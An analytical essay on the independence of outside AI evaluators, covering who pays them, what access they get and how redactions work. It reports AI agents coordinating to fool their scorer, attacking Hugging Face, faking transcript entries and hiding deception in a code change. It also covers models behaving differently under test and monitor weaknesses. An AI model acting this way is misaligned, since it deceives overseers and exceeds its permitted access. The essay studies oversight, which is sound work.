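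For AI, the chance of exposure is probably lower than 10%. In many cases an omission comes to light only if the harm occurs, investigators trace it to the model, and they then discover what the evaluator knew. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 40% and 50%, the chance of exposure is 10%. But AI harms are hard to trace, and if investigators succeed only 4% of the time, the chance of exposure falls to 1%. Exposure would then have to cost the evaluator $200 million to deter the omission, and an evaluator worth $20 million cannot lose that much.

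Random variation in test results also makes a dishonest evaluator harder to catch. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which gave real help toward a pathogen in 3 of 50 trials, has a true rate of 6%. A second evaluator that honestly ran 50 new trials would have a 19% chance of seeing one success or none. So if the first evaluator saw three successes and reported one, repeating the test would not prove that it had lied. With 500 trials, the expected number of successes is 30, and an honest evaluator would almost never see fewer than 10. Larger tests therefore make false reports easier to catch, but they do not help against an evaluator that writes weak prompts or calls a worrying result inconclusive.

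### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they hire themselves. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were often not taking all the measurements.

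With the state regulator's help, the researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. They assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

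Near the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect it. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. In the back-checks, 59% of plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

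The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. The improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. Some false reporting remained, with auditors under the new rules still placing 39% of plants just under the limit for particles, while back-checks found 14% in that range.

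Plants under the new rules also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely high readings at plants under the old rules. When the researchers cap those readings, the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

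Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is because plants cleaned up if an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty, and small violations rarely did. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 50% over.

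Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they called these numbers far from definitive. The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The changes also make one another more effective. If back-checks are the only change, an auditor known for leniency still wins clients. Without back-checks, an auditor can accept higher pay without doing better work.

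An AI evaluator that relies on developers for work has much the same reasons to be lenient as the Gujarat auditors had, but the remedy would be harder to copy. The back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets, with the same methods, and compared the results with a legal limit. Two AI evaluators can get different results because one is better at prompting, and most dangerous capabilities have no legal limit. A useful back-check of an AI evaluation would need a saved copy of the exact model version, the first evaluator's prompts and enough trials to rule out chance. Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls for the day. Similarly, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

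Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. A new evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. For similar reasons, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. The fall in pollution is relevant to AI only if bad reports have consequences. If regulators never act on worrying evaluations, developers have little reason to change, however honest the evaluations are.

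### Whether competition keeps raters honest

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the bias this creates. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt that banks sell to investors in slices. The agency's surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that produced the ratings, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

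More competition among rating agencies can make ratings less reliable, even though an agency with a poor record might be expected to lose customers. In a 2011 study of the corporate bond market, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch gained market share, the ratings of its established rivals, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, became more generous and worse at predicting default. A borrower with more agencies to choose from has a better chance of finding a lenient one.

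By contrast, Han Xia reported in 2014 that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to rate the same company. The two studies suggest that competition among raters helps when they seek business from the people who use ratings, and does harm when they seek it from those being rated.

This is a reason to expect little from having many AI evaluators if developers can choose among them. It is also a reason to prefer evaluators paid by customers or insurers, though this would help less than having investors pay does in the bond market. Investors lose money when a rating is wrong, whereas a model's customers bear little of the harm it does to bystanders. Bonds also default often enough to check a rating agency's record. A catastrophic AI failure may happen once or never, so an evaluator could be too lenient for years without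 anyone being able to tell from its record.

### Who pays AI evaluators in 2026

METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, tries to avoid the conflict by not charging developers. It takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

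METR's budget has grown quickly. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropic donors, as part of roughly $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic contra los peligros*.

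METR still depends on developers for things other than money. They give it many free tokens (the units in which AI companies measure model use) and access it could not get elsewhere. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In the formula above, V includes the value of this access, so V is above zero even though METR charges nothing.

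METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was open to donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half of its funding. It has since barred donations from employees of frontier developers.

Critics have turned to METR's less direct ties. El Destape notes that its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned its links with people and investors close to Anthropic. In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose charitable money includes a stake in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety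 watchdog conflicted* described the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz says his foundation holds all the shares and he does not personally benefit from them. The head of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that Bass places in the chain of funding, says the shares did not go to his organisation.

Such a link, if it existed, would matter because of the sums involved. Forbes estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's valuation in May. If a report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, a stake that size would lose over $70 million, about as much as METR raised in half a year. Such a donor would have a reason to prefer gentle reports, but this does not show that METR has written any. METR's note to donors excludes employees of frontier developers but does not mention people who only own shares in them. Publishing donors' stakes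 would let readers judge the conflict.

METR's published work gives some evidence of independence. OpenAI is one of the companies that supply METR with tokens. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* mentions that METR nevertheless found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations.

METR's study of Anthropic is harder to interpret. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the study found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. That could embarrass the company, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had been saying much the same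 about the speed of progress. Readers can't tell from either report what METR might have left out.

Other evaluators depend on philanthropy too. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and tests model capabilities. A large donor can influence an evaluator's priorities much as a large client can, though it may want different findings. For example, a donor that gives because it fears AI catastrophe might welcome alarming results.

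Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has published a conflict-of-interest policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo says the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries, but in those industries the audited company usually hires the auditor.

More money will not quickly produce more evaluators. According to Business Standard, Barnes said in 2026 that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised. Developers recruit from the same small group of people and can pay them more.

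### What each remedy rewards

The main proposals differ in who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, and what it can still gain by doing a poor job.

| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Remaining temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Developer or regulator | All developers, through a common fund | Please whoever controls the fund |
| Random assignment | Chance | Developer or common fund | Collect the fee and do little work |
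| Public evaluator | Government | Taxpayers | Please ministers or avoid blame |
| Regulatory market | Developer, from private regulators with a licence | Developer | Attract clients by being lenient |
| Reward for catching violations | Depends on the scheme | Government | Report violations that are not there |
| Licensed verifier | Developer, from a list of approved firms | Developer | Be as lenient as the licence allows |

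A levy works best when a regulator also assigns the evaluators. If developers pay into a common fund but still choose their evaluators, a lenient evaluator will get more work. If the regulator assigns the evaluator and the fund pays it, the evaluator doesn't lose the client by writing a critical report. In the formula, d falls to zero, so even a small chance of exposure makes honesty worthwhile.

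Laziness then becomes the main problem. Suppose a proper evaluation costs $1 million and the evaluator receives its fee regardless of quality, so it can save most of the money by barely testing the model. If the regulator back-checks 20% of evaluations and always recognises poor work, the evaluator will do the job properly as long as getting caught costs it more than $5 million. Gujarat's accuracy bonus served a similar purpose without the threat of a ruinous penalty.

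Public evaluators do not need to win clients, but they answer to politicians, and officials may get more blame for a dangerous release than for a needless delay. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and the government approved customers for the preview one by one. Hashim welcomed the government's action but noted that it had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release. Without such a standard, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are being careful, overly cautious or biased.

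Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019 as a way to combine private expertise with public authority. The government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum rate for a given type of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let its clients miss the targets.

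The threat of losing a licence is stronger when the licence protects more business. Suppose the evaluator from the first example, for which exposure has to cost more than $20 million, is now a private regulator. With ten clients, it would lose $50 million in future business if it lost its licence, which is enough to make candour the more profitable choice, but with three clients it would lose only $15 million, which is too little. There are few frontier developers, so a private regulator that served only them might never have enough clients for the threat to work. The government might also hesitate to withdraw a licence if only one or two other firms could take over the work.

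Gujarat's old system shows that licensing auditors may not be enough to keep them honest. Its auditors could lose their certification for false reports, but they still reported falsely on a large scale while the plants hired them and hardly anyone checked their measurements.

Rewarding regulators for each violation they catch can fail to solve this, because a private regulator that prevented every violation would earn nothing. Using a mathematical model, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han argue in a 2023 paper that AI companies would also adjust their behaviour to how closely regulators were watching, so regulators would have little reason to develop better methods. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This scheme requires the government to discover some of the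 misses itself, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

### Audit rules and proposals in the United States

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. It does not require them to hire any. The public can learn from the disclosure whether an outsider looked at the model, but developers can still choose and pay that outsider.

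As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification. It would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them, since its certificate could save them a large sum in court. The attorney general would have to check the certifiers' work closely for the certificate to mean much.

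AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The reporting system could make misconduct more likely to be exposed, especially if an auditor's own staff used it, but auditors would still fear losing clients.

Google has also called for audits of frontier models under government oversight, in a policy framework that Hashim covered in June 2026. Whether such audits would be more independent than today's evaluations depends largely on whether the government chooses the auditor or approves one the developer has chosen.

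*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and contract terms would be standardised so that companies could not shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit roles, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and would resemble the US body that has overseen the auditors of public companies since Sarbanes-Oxley.

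These measures would make biased work more likely to be discovered and increase the consequences for auditors, but developers could still pay them. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some contributors to the proposal work at organisations that could carry out the audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the outcome. Another contributor, Dean Ball, was at a think tank when the proposal appeared in January and had announced a job at OpenAI by late June.

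The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At AAL-2, they get more non-public information and examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, neither of which is feasible yet, auditors would take progressively less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

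A high assurance level would protect an auditor from being fooled by the developer, but it would not by itself protect the public from an auditor that saw a problem and played it down. An audit report would therefore need to state the assurance level, who chose the auditor and who paid it.

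## What may outside evaluators see and publish?

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to see anything the public cannot, and often to publish its findings. Unless a law requires the evaluation, the developer can refuse it, or allow one and refuse all later ones.

### Why developers usually get their terms

Suppose an evaluator values a full report at 100, a restricted report at 30, and what it could learn from the public version of the model at 10. The developer gains 20 in credibility from a restricted report, loses 15 from a full one, and neither gains nor loses if there is no report. The developer will allow only a restricted report, and the evaluator will accept because 30 is better than 10. Holding out for a full report would fail because the developer prefers no report to a full one.

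Now suppose the developer would lose 25 by refusing an evaluation, perhaps because it has publicly promised one. It would then rather accept a full report and lose 15 than refuse, but it would still prefer the restricted report. It will agree to a full report only if every capable evaluator turns down the restricted one, because otherwise it can choose an evaluator that accepts the weaker terms. A rule that set minimum terms for everyone would prevent this.

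Evaluators also have to consider whether developers will invite outsiders again. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe reviewing a serious incident at OpenAI. They write that they knew their review might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected judgment calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

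### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a model | That the model can do something, or that a safeguard fails | Whether better prompting would reveal more, and how the behaviour arose |
| Weights and training records | What happens inside the model and what its training rewarded | How the company uses the model and responds to warnings |
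| Conversations with staff | Which records exist, how the company made them and what else to ask for | Whether the staff's account is complete and true |
| Embedded work | Whether safeguards and procedures work in daily use | Anything outside the agreed systems, dates and topics |

Outside evaluators can get broad query access to a model. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could query both the final model and a version without the usual guardrails. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post.

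A query test that finds a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. OpenAI warned in guidance from May 2026 that a claim about capability is only as strong as the effort to draw the capability out. A standard harness (the software that gives a model its tools) can make a model look weaker than it is by omitting helpful features.

Queries also reveal little about safeguards that the developer changes after the test. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch and that its own testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. The UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

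Training records help explain why a model misbehaves. An evaluator can measure how often a model cheats by querying it, but needs the records to find out whether a particular training run rewarded cheating. With the weights, an evaluator can also study the model's internal workings or retrain it to see what someone who stole it could do. A developer may instead let evaluators query checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training. Those queries can show when a behaviour appeared, but not what inside the model produced it.

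Evaluators can combine several kinds of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws on tests of models that developers shared, information from the developers, and an embedded exercise in which the tester attacked a company's defences to find weaknesses. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity. METR could not have assessed the opportunity just by querying the models, because it depends on each company's internal monitoring and security.

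### The Hugging Face review

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. They began looking for ways to fool the program that scored them, and on 11 July this led them to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

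On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI set the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

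The agreement left out much of what METR had wanted from a full investigation. In that post, which The Decoder summarised, METR had asked whether investigators could trace such behaviour to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. Their scope excluded the origins of the behaviour, the planned fixes and the effectiveness of safeguards. It also excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

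OpenAI planned a two-day visit and then invited the researchers back twice. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, for a total of about 1,300. The researchers also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. If they had accepted the first selection and left after two days, they would have missed more than three quarters of the transcripts they eventually used.

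The researchers took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They needed the credits because many transcripts contained millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days.

The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed more interested in learning how the scorer worked than in stealing answers. They wrongly expected OpenAI's scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, so some developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained such false entries, although all the ones the researchers noticed were small tests.

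The outsiders' discoveries are difficult to separate from what OpenAI already knew. OpenAI's investigation was still under way, its staff supplied the data, and its report drew partly on the outsiders' work. The company had also described earlier events at the Black Hat security conference. People who did not work for OpenAI did, however, give the public a detailed account of the agents' reasoning and cooperation.

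The researchers could test some of what OpenAI told them. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of relevant board activity. They saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it had not.

The evaluators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

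The researchers also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining agents. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The copy of Sol that summarised the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found no instance of Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

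### What a redaction tells the reader

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except the general scope and terms of the review. It limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the unreleased model was trained. It also gave feedback on emphasis and tone. In return, the researchers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. They reported that it had not.

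METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for another, overlapping project at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had company escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

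A made-up example shows how much the right to mark a redaction matters. Suppose that 20 of 100 evaluations find something damaging, and that the developer removes the damaging finding from 10 of those 20 reports. If the removals leave no trace, readers see 90 reports that look clean, and 10 of them (11%) hide a problem.

Now suppose the evaluator marks every removal, and the developer also removes trade secrets from 8 of the 80 harmless reports. Readers can now trust an unmarked report that mentions no damaging finding. Of the 18 marked reports that mention none, 10 (56%) had a damaging finding removed. Readers therefore learn a lot from the marks without seeing the missing text. But the marks also cast suspicion on developers that only protected a trade secret, so the evaluator should be free to say whether a removal affects its conclusions.

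### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's review, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR.

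The researchers say the stated reason was a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or putting anything in writing. Wang's account does not involve an evaluator. She says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, which she had once had access to for work, and that she had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access.

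OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. It denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders cannot check what information the researchers shared, whether a written rule forbade it, or whether OpenAI has kept other employees who did the same. METR presumably knows what Balesni and Korbak told it, but declined to comment to NPR. Mowshowitz acknowledges that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for saying so little about former employees, but he finds the researchers more believable because of the company's record.

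The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking it to honour its promises on outside evaluators, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the statement is weak evidence that it did. Doing something it would rather not do, such as giving evaluators more access, would be stronger evidence.

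Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make evaluations less informative. If an engineer thinks that answering an evaluator's question carries a 2% chance of losing a job worth $1 million to her, answering has an expected cost of $20,000 and usually gains her nothing. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would reduce employees' fear of dismissal without requiring the company to discuss the three cases. OpenAI's policy already prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns and recognises their right to report to government agencies, but that right does not cover reporting to METR, which is a private nonprofit.

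### From "employee-level" access to the November agreements

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Balesni later described watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

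OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". OpenAI tied the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
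|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with agreed models, periods and staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
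| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. METR may decide what to look for in its assigned run and how to look for it. It may use checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and the monitoring system's records. A second METR assessment, of the monitoring, was still under discussion. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than oversight.

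Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed published terms. Six Apollo researchers will test four claims, one of which is that training did not reward models for subverting control. They will see relevant code, datasets and training results, and can query checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because the data make the company look bad, but Apollo cannot check that promise for material it never sees.

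Apollo will publish two reports, covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes that outsiders may still struggle to check how Apollo reached those conclusions.

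The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from logs. Otherwise, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to the copy of an NPR report in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee with bad news would therefore have to let OpenAI know that she wanted to talk, weeks after it fired two people who say they lost their jobs for talking to evaluators.

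Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A later Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, may partly address this by examining how test results inform decisions to release models.

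Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and sets different terms for each of them. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. An evaluator who has seen one company's methods could take them to a rival. This risk justifies confidentiality agreements and supervised devices, but it is a weaker reason to keep evaluators from hearing employees' safety concerns, because the same agreements could cover those conversations.

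OpenAI can drop an unwelcome evaluator by letting its agreement expire, since Apollo's ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks. Evaluators could be candid at less risk if the agreements ran longer, or renewed automatically unless OpenAI publicly explained its refusal. Apollo's four months would run until mid-March 2027 even if it had started on the day of the announcement. For now, the published results of embedded work at OpenAI come from the summer's test of its monitoring.

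Anthropic appears to have gone further in October, when it gave METR access that RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* also describes as employee-level. But that phrase covers only what evaluators may see. Employees normally cannot publish what they learn at work, so an evaluator with the same access and the same duty of confidentiality could be unable to tell the public anything it learned.

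### Testing without permission

Anyone can test a public model without signing an agreement and publish the results without the developer's approval. However, these researchers don't get access to the developer's training records or staff. Many useful tests also involve getting a model to do something its terms of use forbid, and the developer can respond by closing the researcher's account.

In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers. That policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It also concerns the search for security flaws, so a study of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not qualify.

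A developer could offer a safe harbour from lawsuits and bans to researchers who follow stated rules, such as coordinated disclosure. But someone trying to misuse the model could claim to be a researcher. An independent body could vet applicants, which would also keep the developer from approving only researchers friendly to it.

Such protection would also strengthen the bargaining position of evaluators that negotiate for access. In the first example, the evaluator accepted a restricted report worth 30 because testing the public model was worth only 10. If being able to test that model freely and safely raised this value to 35, the evaluator would reject the restricted offer. The developer would then have to offer better terms or give up the credibility it wanted from the evaluation.

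## Do rival developers warn one another about safety problems?

Rival developers can often make the best use of a safety finding because they build similar models, test them in similar ways and sometimes hire the same evaluators. If one company warned the others quickly, they could avoid repeating its failure without waiting for a regulator to act.

### Who pays for a warning and who benefits

Economists call street lighting a public good because many people can benefit from it at once, whether or not they helped pay for it. A warning that a common test setup has a flaw works the same way. Every developer that hears the warning can check its own setup, and bystanders are safer too. But the developer that sends it has to admit a failure, create a document that lawyers may later demand, and perhaps reveal what it is building.

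Suppose developers A and B each find one problem a year that the other is about to run into. A warning costs the sender $3 million and saves the recipient $5 million. The table shows what each developer gains or loses, in millions of dollars, compared with a year when neither sends a warning.

| | B warns | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A warns** | A +2, B +2 | A −3, B +5 |
| **A stays silent** | A +5, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

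If B warns, A makes 5 by staying silent and only 2 by warning. If B stays silent, A makes nothing by staying silent and loses 3 by warning. A does better by staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent and make nothing, when they could have made 2 each by warning. If each warning would also spare outsiders $10 million of harm a year, the developers' silence leaves outsiders with $20 million of harm a year that the table doesn't include.

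### What would change the numbers

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help AI companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little harm from cooperating when the other side does not, little advantage from not cooperating when the other side does, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

Trust can grow if the companies expect to keep dealing with each other. A can warn B every year until B stays silent, then stop for good, and B can do the same. Silence now saves A $3 million once but costs it $2 million in every later year. Ignoring interest, warning pays if

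δ ≥ c / b

where δ is the chance each year that the relationship lasts another year, c is the cost of a warning to its sender, and b is its value to the recipient. With these figures, δ has to be at least 60%.

This assumes that B notices A's silence, but B may never learn that A had anything to report. If B discovers only a quarter of A's silences, δ has to be at least 86%.

Anonymised reporting makes a warning cheaper to send. If an intermediary passes on the warning without the sender's name, and this cuts the cost from $3 million to $1 million, the original threshold falls from 60% to 20%. Anonymity also makes it harder to reciprocate, since B can't tell which companies to help in return and which to stop helping. The intermediary could solve this by privately tracking who contributes and cutting off companies that receive warnings but don't send any.

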